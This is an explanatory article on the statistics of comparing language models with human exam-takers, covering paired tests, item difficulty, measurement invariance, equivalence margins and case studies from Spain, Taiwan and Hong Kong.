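When a model and a panel answer the same questions, researchers can subtract the share of people who got each question right from the model's score on it, then average the differences. This paired analysis is more precise than comparing two totals if the two sides tend to find the same questions hard, because much of the luck in the choice of questions then cancels out. For two scores A and B,

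variance of the difference = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B)

where SE is the standard error, and the correlation is between the two sides' scores on individual questions.

According to Wang, two models would normally have to differ by about 11 points on a 164-question programming test for the gap to be significant. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

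Pairing will probably help less when comparing people with models than when comparing two models trained on similar text, because people and models have less in common. The top model correctly answered 10 of the 12 *DiagnosticIQ* questions that every practitioner missed. If people and models tend to miss different questions, the correlation between their scores is low and pairing hardly helps. The correlation could even be negative, and an unpaired analysis would then understate the uncertainty in the comparison.

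Even a paired comparison can be inconclusive when the test is very short. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the best model answered five more questions correctly than the best person. The evidence for the model would be strongest if it got every question right that the person did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to win each of those five questions, and the probability that the same one won all five would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

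If the questions come in groups, the analysis has to account for the grouping. The 5,180 questions in *DiagnosticIQ* are grouped by rule. Comparing the top two models question by question gives a p-value of 0.15, but comparing them rule by rule gives 0.51.

### Models with random effects for people and questions

A mixed-effects model, a statistical model and not a language model, can account for both people and questions in one analysis. It predicts each answer separately:

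log-odds of a correct answer = constant + model effect + test-taker's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds expresses a probability in a form that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The model effect is zero for people, and for a language model it measures how much better or worse the model does than people. The abilities and difficulties are random effects, meaning the analysis treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies.

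Psychologists have used such methods for years, because in many experiments they show a sample of words or pictures to a sample of people. The review *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* warns that treating only the people as a sample can seriously bias the results.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this approach to a task about the meaning of "if" sentences, counting each language model as one participant. Leaving out either the differences between participants or the differences between items made the analysis fit the data much worse, and the items mattered more. Under one set of instructions, people and models did about equally well on the baseline type of sentence, but changing the instructions affected the models very differently. Estimating only a single overall effect would have hidden this variation.

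For an exam, the analysis should usually let the difference between the model and people vary from question to question, since some questions are hard for people but easy for models. Otherwise, the analysis assumes that the model has the same advantage on every question, and the interval is too narrow. The analysis can also handle people who answered different questions, because it estimates how hard each question is. This approach would have suited the pronoun study, which mostly compared overall scores and acknowledges that differences in difficulty may have influenced its results.

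These analyses still need enough data. Nine people are too few to estimate well how much people vary, whatever the method. Results from a single language model apply only to that model and cannot show how models in general would do.

### Choosing a panel size in advance

Researchers can use the same formulas before recruiting anyone. First, they decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the standard error of the difference should be at most

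10 / 2.8 = 3.6 points

which is a variance of about 12.8. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.)

Next, they estimate how much people, questions and answers vary. Suppose the person and residual variances are 130 and 1,200, as in *DiagnosticIQ*. The question-by-question difference between the model and the human average also has a variance, which would be about 2,600 if the model scores 55% and its results have a correlation of 0.3 with people's. The variance of the overall difference is then

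130 / *P* + 2,600 / *Q* + 1,200 / number of human answers

With 200 questions, the middle term is 13, which alone exceeds the limit, so no panel would be large enough. With 400 questions, it falls to 6.5, and a panel of 22 people who answer every question would be enough.

Few people would answer 400 questions, but researchers can divide them evenly among participants, as in BrainBench. If each person answers a random 40, the study needs 26 people, compared with 22 if everyone answers all 400, and the total number of answers falls from 8,800 to about 1,040. Dividing the questions is well worthwhile when researchers only need an average.

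The variance estimates are the weak point. A standard deviation of 12.7 points, calculated from nine people's scores, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 9 to 24 points. The person term depends on the square of this figure, so the number of people needed to keep it at a given size could vary eightfold. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations in which pilot studies were usually too small to plan the main study precisely, and proposes borrowing estimates from earlier benchmarks. Messing is more optimistic about small pilots, which can at least show which design change would help most. It is sensible to use both a pilot and earlier benchmarks, and to plan for the less favourable estimate.

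The expected size of the difference matters just as much. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* calculated that 13 participants per group would be enough for its main comparison, assuming a large effect and treating only participants as a sample. That may be enough to show that a strong model beats crowdworkers by 40 points. But detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people and four times as many questions, so a study comparing a model with domain experts who score within a few points of it may need hundreds of people and thousands of questions. Researchers who cannot get samples that large can still publish the comparison, with an interval that shows either side might be ahead.

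## Whether the same score means the same thing

A large panel and a long test can show precisely how many questions people and a model get right, but not whether equal scores mean equal knowledge. A person's exam score is useful mainly because of what usually goes with it, and the same things may not go with a model's score.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

A pharmacology exam might ask about 50 drugs out of several hundred. A student who knows 45 of them almost certainly knows many of the drugs the exam left out, because students learn from courses and textbooks that cover them together.

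Exams can also test whether someone understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few questions are enough to test this because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, it might answer those questions correctly and still fail on others.

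Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, most of them from 2024, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, while random guessing would have misclassified half.

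The study did not test people on these tasks. The claim that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes rests on the researchers' own judgement of some of the failures, and plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. Newer models would probably do better. The results make it plausible, but do not show, that a correct definition was weaker evidence of understanding in these models than in people.

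Models also differ in how reliably one right answer predicts another. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its easy questions into sets of four similar versions. Even the weakest of 18 models nearly always got at least one of its 16 answers to a set right, but it got all 16 right in only 18.6% of the sets, compared with 92.4% for the best model.

### One difficulty scale for everyone

Test designers have a precise way to ask whether an exam works the same way for two groups. The simplest version uses the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, a statistical formula that gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty:

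chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher. The formula does not account for lucky guesses. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) uses a longer version that adds a minimum chance from guessing and a number for how sharply each item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

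A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, whichever group they belong to. In the one-parameter model, this means that each item has the same difficulty for both groups. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of the other. A group can do better on every item without differential item functioning if its members are more able.

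In an invented example, a person and a model both have an ability of 1 in pharmacology. One item asks how two rarely used drugs interact. Its difficulty is 2 for people, because few students have read about the interaction, and 0 for models, because many websites repeat the drugs' safety leaflets.

- Person: 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 2)) = 1 / (1 + 2.72) = 27%
- Model: 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73%

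Items that require reading a handwritten drug chart could favour the person by as much as the leaflet items favour the model. On an exam with 50 items of each kind, both would be expected to score 50%. But if next year's exam had 80 leaflet items and 20 chart items, the person would be expected to score about 36% and the model about 64%. If a single difficulty scale applied to both, test-takers of equal ability would have equal expected scores on any mix of items.

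An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) and still be a good item. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. Similarly, the French trivia questions on which models did badly may have been good questions about things the models didn't know.

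Researchers can put language models on a human ability scale without checking for invariance. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) fits the one-parameter model to people's answers, then uses the resulting item difficulties, unchanged, to calculate abilities for language models. This gives comparable numbers, but they mean the same thing for both groups only if the items' difficulties for people also apply to language models.

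### GPT-4 and Brazilian students

In an early comparison with Brazilian students, Locatelli and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text, on the 2022 national university entrance exam. GPT-4's overall score was close to that of students at the sixth of eight socioeconomic levels, but its strengths were very different from theirs.

| | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics | All |
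|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% | 68% |
| Students, sixth level | 86% | 82% | 42% | 56% | 67% |

The student figures probably count each group's most popular answers, so they may not describe a typical student. GPT-4 also had to answer without writing out any working, which probably explains much of its poor mathematics score. Later models did much better, but anyone who had seen only the totals in the table would have badly misjudged how GPT-4 would do on a mathematics exam.

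Locatelli and colleagues also compared which answers students and models chose. The models' answers were closer to those of wealthier students in most subjects, but this was almost entirely because wealthier students got more questions right. A student's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in how well their answers matched a model's, and adding socioeconomic status did not improve the prediction. The researchers conclude that the models' answers did not represent any group of students.

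### Spain's specialty exams

The most detailed recent comparison of item difficulty for people and models comes from Spain, where graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy sit national exams for places in specialty training. García-Hidalgo, Campos Pavón and colleagues used all 839 valid four-option items from the four exams of January 2026.

The study tested 12 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Six used GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, with either a neutral prompt or one that told it to answer as an expert. The other six used Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 with the same two kinds of prompt. Each configuration took the exams once.

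GPT-5.2, at high effort with the neutral prompt, got the best result, 94.8% (795 of 839). It got 99.5% in medicine, 97.1% in pharmacy, 92.4% in psychology and 90.5% in nursing. The weakest configuration, Claude Haiku, got 85.2% overall. With blanks counted as wrong, the average candidate got 65.3% in medicine, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing.

To see whether people and models found the same items difficult, the researchers compared each item's facility, the share of test-takers who got it right. They left blank answers out of the human figure and calculated the model figure across 12 configurations. On the 828 items with complete data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models ranked the items in the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

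But the correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret because the models got most items right. All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 668 of the 828 items (80.7%), so the results can't show which of those items were harder for models. This would lower the correlation even if people and models shared a single difficulty scale.

The researchers therefore simulated the results they would expect if the models and candidates shared a scale. They used the one-parameter model, set each item's difficulty from the candidates' results, and gave every configuration the same extra ability, just enough to match the models' actual average. Across 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, and none gave a value as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 items that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but there were actually 147.

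No item was easy for people (at least 80% correct) but hard for models (below 50%). The simulations also produced no such items when models had a large lead, so their absence does not show that people have no strengths of their own. *Humanity's First Exam* looked for questions like this and found them, and 73% of the models' wrong answers there involved visual perception.

### How much the Spanish result shows

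The simulation allowed for the ceiling, so the ceiling alone does not explain the low correlation. The choice of models is a bigger problem. The 12 configurations use only four models from two companies, and half of the configurations use GPT-5.2.

If one student sat the same exam 12 times, they would get most items right every time or wrong every time. The results would show that student's gaps in knowledge, but little about which items students in general find hard. The simulation seems to treat the 12 configurations as independent test-takers. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a shared scale would then give a Pearson correlation of about 0.68. With only three independent test-takers, the correlation would be about 0.45, close to the 0.42 that the researchers observed. By the same calculation, a single human candidate who got 93% of the items right would show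 a correlation of only about 0.3.

One of the study's checks also suggests that most of the configurations added little information. When the researchers kept only the three Claude models and one configuration of GPT-5.2, the rank correlation was still 0.40. If the 12 test-takers had been independent, dropping eight should have lowered it noticeably.

The questions that were hard for the models clearly did not closely match those that were hard for the candidates, but a few strong candidates might not have matched the rest much better. Testing this would require individual candidates' answers, but the researchers had only totals. For the same reason, they could not formally test for measurement invariance or differential item functioning, and they do not claim to have shown that people and models rely on different abilities.

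A smaller limitation is that the models did not receive the images for 24 of the nursing and pharmacy items in the comparison, which made those items harder for models regardless of their difficulty for people. The missing images can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation was lowest in medicine (0.30), where models did receive the images. The study also covers only one year and did not check whether the models had seen similar questions in training.

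The models' mistakes looked fairly similar to the candidates'. Across 672 wrong answers, models chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as candidates. The similarity may just mean that some wrong options are more plausible than others, for both people and models.

### Evidence from more models and other subjects

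In studies with more models, too, a question's difficulty for people poorly predicts its difficulty for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 models with students on medical, English and mathematics questions. The 667 medical questions came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and more than 300 medical students answered each one.

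The researchers asked models to predict how difficult each item would be for students. The average correlation with the real difficulties was 0.28, and only 0.13 on the medical items. They then used the one-parameter model to calculate difficulties from the models' own right and wrong answers. These matched the students' difficulties even less well. Ceiling effects probably contributed, since the models easily answered many of the hard items correctly. The result does not depend on just two companies' models.

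Säuberli and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which reveals more about easy items. They tested 18 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on school and English-language exams. On intermediate-level English reading items, the correlation between this probability and human facility ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. It was usually weaker on other items, and on some history items for fourth-graders it was negative, meaning that models tended to assign higher probabilities to the right answers on items that pupils found harder.

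*Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the match can differ greatly from model to model. The study tested models on 104 questions from Rosalind, a website that teaches people to analyse DNA and protein sequences. Between 110 and 68,760 people had tried each question. GPT-5.2 did best overall, answering 80 questions (77%) correctly.

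The table compares results on the 20 questions people found easiest, which 82% of people got right on average, and the 20 they found hardest, which 41% got right. The numbers in brackets are rough estimates of how a model with the same total over the 40 questions would score on each set if the same difficulty scale applied to models and people.

| Model | 20 easiest for people | 20 hardest for people |
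|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 (19) | 13 (14) |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 (14) | 7 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 11 (13) | 6 (4) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8 (12) | 7 (3) |

GPT-5.2's results fit a shared scale well. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, did almost as well on the hardest questions as on the easiest, so the human success rate said little about which ones it would get right. With 20 questions in each group, differences of one or two are easily due to chance, but all three older models deviate in the same direction. (The study also says that every model failed four of the 20 easiest questions, which can't be true if GPT-5.2 got all 20 right.)

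The human figures are imperfect because people chose which questions to try. If mostly strong users attempted the hardest ones, those questions are even harder than they look, and the older models fit a shared scale even less well.

Some items are difficult for models for reasons that have little to do with biology. On one question, GPT-4o correctly worked out which amino acids a piece of RNA codes for, then made a mistake writing out the final sequence. It loses the same credit as a person who got the question wrong because they didn't know the genetic code.

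### The argument against giving human tests to AI

Some researchers think such problems are reason enough to stop using human tests on AI. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare the practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

Some researchers argue that a model's test score may not measure the same trait as a person's. Test designers calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. Nobody would use a university entrance test to assess young children, for example. The trait may also not exist in a model in the form that the test assumes. Researchers therefore need to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same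 trait in the same way in both groups, before they compare the scores, but they usually don't check for it.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality test. One item asks whether someone is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the test 100 times, open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

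This example is weaker than it looks because 100 runs of one model are not 100 different test-takers, and the researchers acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. If a test-taker agrees both that they are talkative and that they are quiet, we learn little about their personality.

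An exam is different because its items have right answers. If a model correctly names the drug that treats a disease, the answer is useful whether or not the model has anything like a doctor's knowledge. The argument is strongest against claims that a model is as intelligent as a graduate or knows medicine as a doctor does, and much weaker against the claim that it answered more exam questions correctly than doctors did.

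Sühr and colleagues propose developing tests specifically for AI, based on traits that distinguish models from each other. Such tests could help people choose between models, but a hospital could not learn from them alone whether a model answers questions better than its staff. Test developers would also have to decide which models to calibrate the tests on. This is a problem because, although thousands of models are available, many are variations on a few originals, and new models keep replacing old ones.

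### Comparing answers without a shared trait

The narrower claim, that a model answered more exam items correctly than human candidates did, does not require measurement invariance. Suppose a model gets 95% of a pharmacy exam right and candidates average 61%. If the conditions were fair and the answer key is sound, the claim holds even if the model reached its answers in a completely different way. Similarly, a company can use a computer to check calculations without knowing whether it has the same arithmetical ability as an accountant.

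The claim can also cover new questions of the same kind. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source. This is true of both people and models, provided the model hasn't already seen the first sample. The comparison is therefore useful to a publisher that wants help answering practice questions, or to a student who wants a tutor for this exam.

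But a change in the mix of questions can reverse the result, as in the invented pharmacology example. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark, has 1,763 law questions in one category and only 303 chemistry questions in another. On these two categories alone, a model that scores 90% in law and 50% in chemistry would get 84% overall. A team of people who score 80% in law and 90% in chemistry would get about 81%. The model would be ahead by nearly three points, even though it was 40 points behind in chemistry. Publishing a separate score for each topic lets readers use the ones they need.

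Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but warn that these rankings hold reliably on new tasks only when the models were trained on the same data. People and language models don't learn from the same data, so a model's lead over people on one exam is weak evidence that it would lead on a different kind of task.

### From the exam to the job

The educational researcher Michael Kane described the use of a test score as a chain of inferences that is only as strong as the weakest one. García-Hidalgo and colleagues apply this framework to the Spanish exams. The table adds what supports each inference when the test-taker is a doctor.

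| Step | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | the official answer key | the same key |
| Generalization: from this exam to similar ones | doctors who do well would usually do well on another year's exam | plausible, but each configuration took one exam in each subject, once |
| Extrapolation: from exams to work | a medical degree and years of practical training | needs separate evidence |
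| Decision: from the score to an action | a supervised training place | depends on the proposed use |

The scoring step is sound for models, apart from any errors in the answer key. Testing generalization mostly requires more data, such as the models' scores on exams from other years that they have not seen. A leading model that scores above 90% in all four professions would probably do well on next year's exams too.

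The argument fails at extrapolation, the step from exam score to performance in practice, because a doctor's score comes with years of practical training and a model's does not. Spain's health ministry uses the exam, together with academic records, to rank medical graduates for about 9,300 training places. It does not need the exam to show that a candidate can examine a patient or notice that someone is getting worse. Concluding that a model can do these things would mean relying on the exam score alone, which isn't enough evidence even for a person.

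To learn whether exam scores predict how well models do professional work, researchers would need to test models on the work itself, such as writing treatment plans from real patient records, and check whether models with higher scores do it better. Adding more exam questions would not show this. The check is difficult when the best models all score around 94%, because scores that close cannot predict which model would be much better at the work.

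The decision step also depends on the consequences of mistakes. The Spanish exams deduct one point for any wrong answer, whether it would harm a patient or make no practical difference. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had two Claude models judge whether following the wrong answers could plausibly cause harm. One flagged 6.3% of the errors it reviewed and the other 11.7%, and they often disagreed about which errors were potentially harmful. No clinician checked these judgements, so the true share could be higher or lower.

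A model's stated confidence could make some decisions safer. When the researchers asked the models how certain they were, GPT-5.2 gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one almost 90% of the time. A clinic could have a doctor check the answers that the model was unsure about, but it would first have to find out whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well for real patients as it does for exam questions.

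## When a top model does not beat degree holders

In May 2025, Cao, Zhu and colleagues published *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, which tested 20 models on 26,698 multiple-choice questions and compared models with people on 100 questions specific to Hong Kong. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 20 models, did not outscore the people with a post-secondary degree, particularly on questions written in Cantonese.

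The model may well have known less about Hong Kong than educated people do, but there are other possible explanations. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, or the degree holders may in effect have been specialists. The model may have been old or badly prompted. The test may also consist of questions that models had already got wrong, or the answer key may contain errors. Researchers can check each of these possibilities.

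### A worked example with twelve graduates

Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly, and 12 graduates average 76% on the same questions, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The graduates lead by four points. A simple calculation shows how uncertain that lead is:

- Standard error of the graduates' average: 10 / √12 = 2.9 points
- Standard error of the model's score: √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 4.5 points
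- Standard error of the difference: √(2.9² + 4.5²) = 5.3 points

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference gives a 95% confidence interval from about 14 points behind the graduates to 6 points ahead, so the model could be much weaker than graduates like these or somewhat stronger.

This calculation is simplified. With only 12 graduates, the multiplier should be a little larger than 1.96. The calculation also leaves out the change in the graduates' average that a different set of questions would have caused, which the variance formula for small samples takes into account. Both corrections would widen the interval, but a paired analysis, question by question, might narrow it. The calculation covers only one run of the model with one prompt.

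Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of questions. Even with unlimited graduates, the interval would run from about 13 points behind to 5 ahead. The Hong Kong comparison also used 100 questions, so a model that scored around 75% would have a margin of error of eight or nine points, not counting uncertainty about the human test-takers.

### Neither worse nor equal

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. In the example they do not, so neither the model nor the graduates significantly outperformed the other. Readers could form opposite impressions depending on whether they are told only that the model did not significantly outperform the graduates or only the reverse.

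Neither sentence means that the two sides are equal, since a 14-point deficit is also compatible with the data. To show that they are similar, researchers have to choose a margin before they see the results. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. A non-inferiority test then asks whether the model is at most that much worse than people, and the model passes if the whole interval lies above the negative margin. An equivalence test also requires the model to be at most that much better, so the interval has to fit between the two margins. (Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, because they combine two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

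The table shows how the two approaches can disagree when the margin is five points.

| Interval for the model's lead | Ordinary test | Test with a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| −14 to +6 | no significant difference | inconclusive |
| −14 to −6 | model significantly worse | worse by more than the margin |
| −4 to −1 | model significantly worse | equivalent |
| −3 to +9 | no significant difference | non-inferior, possibly better |
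| +1 to +4 | model significantly better | equivalent |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for the first and fourth rows, but only the fourth is evidence that the model is about as good as people. A very large study can produce a result like the third row, where the model is almost certainly worse, but by too little to matter.

If researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make almost any two scores count as equivalent. With a margin of 15 points, even the scores in the first row would qualify. A sensible margin depends on how people will use the model, and it should be much smaller than the gap between clearly different groups, such as first-year and third-year trainees.

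Showing non-inferiority takes a lot of data. If the model and the graduates were equally good, a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would need a standard error of about 5 / 2.8 = 1.8 points to have an 80% chance of success. By the simple calculation above, that requires about 1,000 questions and 85 graduates.

### "Comparable" to dietetics students

The word "comparable" often appears in studies that did not test for equivalence. In *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge*, Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots an 88-point nutrition questionnaire. They ran the test in January 2024 and published the results in December 2025, when the chatbots they had tested were nearly two years old. The human scores came from a 2016 study, in which 96 dietetics students averaged 79.3 points and 89 students of English averaged 67.7.

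ChatGPT-4 scored 82, ChatGPT-3.5 79, Microsoft Copilot 78 and Google Bard 70. The chatbots' average of 77.3 was significantly higher than the English students' average and, according to Bragazzi and colleagues, comparable to the dietetics students'. However, the researchers used an analysis of variance and a follow-up test, which can detect differences between averages but cannot establish that two groups are similar.

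If the four chatbots are a sample of chatbots in general, the 95% interval for their average extends about eight points on either side. Chatbots could then average anywhere from 10 points below the dietetics students to 6 points above them, even if the students' average were known exactly. At the low end, chatbots would score about 69, much closer to the English students than to the dietetics students.

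A claim about a single chatbot could be stronger. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.3 points below the dietetics students' average, but averaging its score with Bard's 70 hid how close they were. If only this questionnaire matters and the students' scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 points behind to 0.9 ahead, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of three points.

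Bragazzi and colleagues also compared the chatbots with 451 people: the students, 185 members of the public and 81 people contacted through a charity that supports overweight people. In early 2024, ChatGPT-4, then a leading model, scored higher on general nutrition knowledge than the average for every demographic group, including the 212 people with a degree or higher.

### The wrong model or an unreadable answer

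"The best model" in a study is only the best one that the researchers tested. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 small and medium-sized open models on licensing questions in traditional Chinese medicine. The majority vote of three licensed practitioners scored 64.9%. Nine models scored higher, all from the Chinese Qwen family, and the top one, which dates from 2024, scored 86.7%. If the study had included only its Western models, Gemma and OLMo, the best score would have been 46.4%, and a reader might have concluded that AI was far behind practitioners.

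Larger models did not always score higher. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 39.6% on the full set of questions, while a Qwen model with an eighth as many scored 60.8%. The researchers think the most plausible reason is that the Qwen models were trained on far more Chinese text.

A model can also choose the right answer and get no credit for it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, describe a prompt that illustrated the answer format with a traditional Chinese character used for numbering lists. Mistral-Large, an open model with 675 billion parameters, followed the example and answered with such characters instead of the letters A to D. The marking program could not read these answers, and the model scored 58.2%, the lowest of the models tested. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, it scored 83.9%, the highest.

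If graduates had averaged 70% on that test, the same model would have been 12 points behind them with one prompt and 14 points ahead with the other. The faulty prompt hardly affected another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which lost only 17 of 60,389 answers, so checking a prompt on one model doesn't show that it works for all models. Publishing the share of answers that the program could not read would reveal most failures of this kind.

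Better test conditions sometimes barely raise a model's score. On questions about accounting and auditing law, doubling the amount of text a model could generate before answering raised its score by only 0.2 points. The model finished 130 questions that it had not finished before, but failed to finish 103 others that it had. If a model still trails people after researchers have fixed the format and given it more room to reason, lack of knowledge becomes a much more likely explanation.

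### Taiwan's exams in 2024

Some of these explanations apply to a well-known result from Taiwan. Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) collected 22,690 exam questions for *TMMLU+*, covering 66 subjects from school to professional level. For 44 subjects, they also had figures on how many people answered each question correctly.

| | People | Qwen-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 62.9% | 63.9% | 61.7% |
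| Social sciences | 72.1% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| Humanities | 69.5% | 52.1% | 49.2% |
| Other | 68.5% | 60.6% | 57.0% |
| Average | 68.2% | 62.1% | 58.4% |

(Qwen-72B's four category scores average 61.6%, so the published 62.1% may be a slip.)

The best model was about six points behind people, and the largest gap was in the humanities. In this suite, that category is mostly law, taxation, trust management and anti-money-laundering rules. These subjects depend on Taiwanese rules, which probably appear less often in the training data of a model trained mainly on text from elsewhere. Qwen-72B answered only 41.6% of the full set of taxation questions correctly.

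The people also had an advantage because the human scores come from exam takers, who have normally studied the subject they are tested on. Different people usually sit the tax and physics exams, so the 68.2% reflects candidates who each prepared for their own subject. A typical graduate might do badly on both exams. Some of the exams are for pupils in junior secondary school, so not all the exam takers held degrees. Giving the same questions to graduates from other fields would show how much of the gap was due to preparation.

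Prompting explains part of the gap for GPT-4 but not for Qwen-72B. The comparison with people used prompts without worked examples. Over all 66 subjects, five examples raised GPT-4's score from 60.3% to 67.5%, while Qwen-72B improved by only 0.4 points. If GPT-4 gained as much on the 44 subjects with human results, it would score 65.6%, less than three points behind people instead of nearly ten. Claude 3 Opus rose from 41.1% to 64.2%. Five examples can't add that much knowledge of dozens of subjects, so its score without them must have seriously understated its knowledge.

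Tam and colleagues also report that Qwen-72B outperformed people on hard questions, defined as those that at most 25% of people answered correctly. But each question has four options, so random guessing should, on average, do at least as well as people on these questions, and outperforming people on them is not evidence of special knowledge.

The best evidence about newer models comes from *OpenTWBench*, which has 255,854 questions in 148 subjects, drawn from largely the same official exams. By October 2026, the best model, one of Google's Gemini models, had scored 96.4% on a sample of about 22,000 questions. Subtracting 68.2% from that score would not give a valid lead over people, because the researchers removed questions that also appear in the 2024 suite and their leaderboard lists only models. But exam takers would have to average more than 96% to still be ahead, which is hard to believe,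 so the 2024 deficit almost certainly reflected the models of the time.

### Local knowledge as expertise

Degree holders can be experts in a subject they never studied. An accountant who grew up in Hong Kong has followed its politics, read its street signs and probably spoken Cantonese every day for decades. On a test about Hong Kong, that person resembles a domain expert, and the accountancy degree may contribute little to their score.

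Testing two more groups would help to separate the effects of education from those of local knowledge: Hong Kong residents without a degree, and graduates from elsewhere who read Chinese well.

| | Local residents | People from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 80% | 55% |
| Without a degree | 74% | 48% |

Here the model trails local degree holders by ten points, but it also trails locals who never went to university and scores well above graduates from elsewhere. "The model did not beat locals" therefore describes the result much better than "the model did not beat degree holders", though the latter is true of the people tested. If the researchers had tested only local graduates, reweighting by education could not have revealed this.

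### Chosen questions and wrong answers

When researchers keep only the questions that some models got wrong, scores can also fall for models that had no part in the selection. *OpenTWBench* includes a second test, about everyday life in Taiwan. The researchers started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had answered incorrectly. Qwen3.8-27B was not among the seven, but its score fell from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the questions they kept.

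Suppose graduates would average 65% on the full set. If the selection did not affect their score, it would turn a seven-point win for Qwen3.8-27B into a six-point loss. Graduates would probably lose some points too, because a few of the discarded questions are easy for everyone. As with other filtered tests, measuring the effect on the gap requires both sides' scores from before the selection. The 100 questions in the Hong Kong study were specific to the region, and Cao and colleagues do not describe choosing them by the models' mistakes, though choosing local topics can still favour local people.

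Errors in the answer key are a less likely explanation for a large gap, since they usually lower both scores. They lower the model's score more if the human test-takers make the same mistake as the key, for example because both follow the same outdated textbook. In the 2024 Taiwanese suite, *OpenTWBench* found 821 groups of repeated questions, and the official answers truly disagreed in only one. This check misses an error repeated every time a question is reused, but the key seems far too consistent for errors to explain a six-point gap.

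Cao and colleagues checked 300 Hong Kong questions that language models had converted to multiple choice and found that 97.7% were correct. (Their 96% figure for 200 labels seems to refer to the subject categories that models assigned, not the answers.) If the 100 questions in the human test had a similar error rate, about two would be faulty. Two faulty questions could matter if the model and the degree holders scored nearly the same, but not if their scores were ten points apart.

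Experts checking the answer key for errors should review questions the model was marked right on, especially those that many people missed, as well as questions it was marked wrong on. They should not know who gave which answer. If they review only the questions on which the model disagreed with the key, the model's score can only rise or stay the same. They would miss every question on which the model agreed with a wrong key, and people who answered those questions correctly would still lose marks.

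### Evidence that the knowledge is missing

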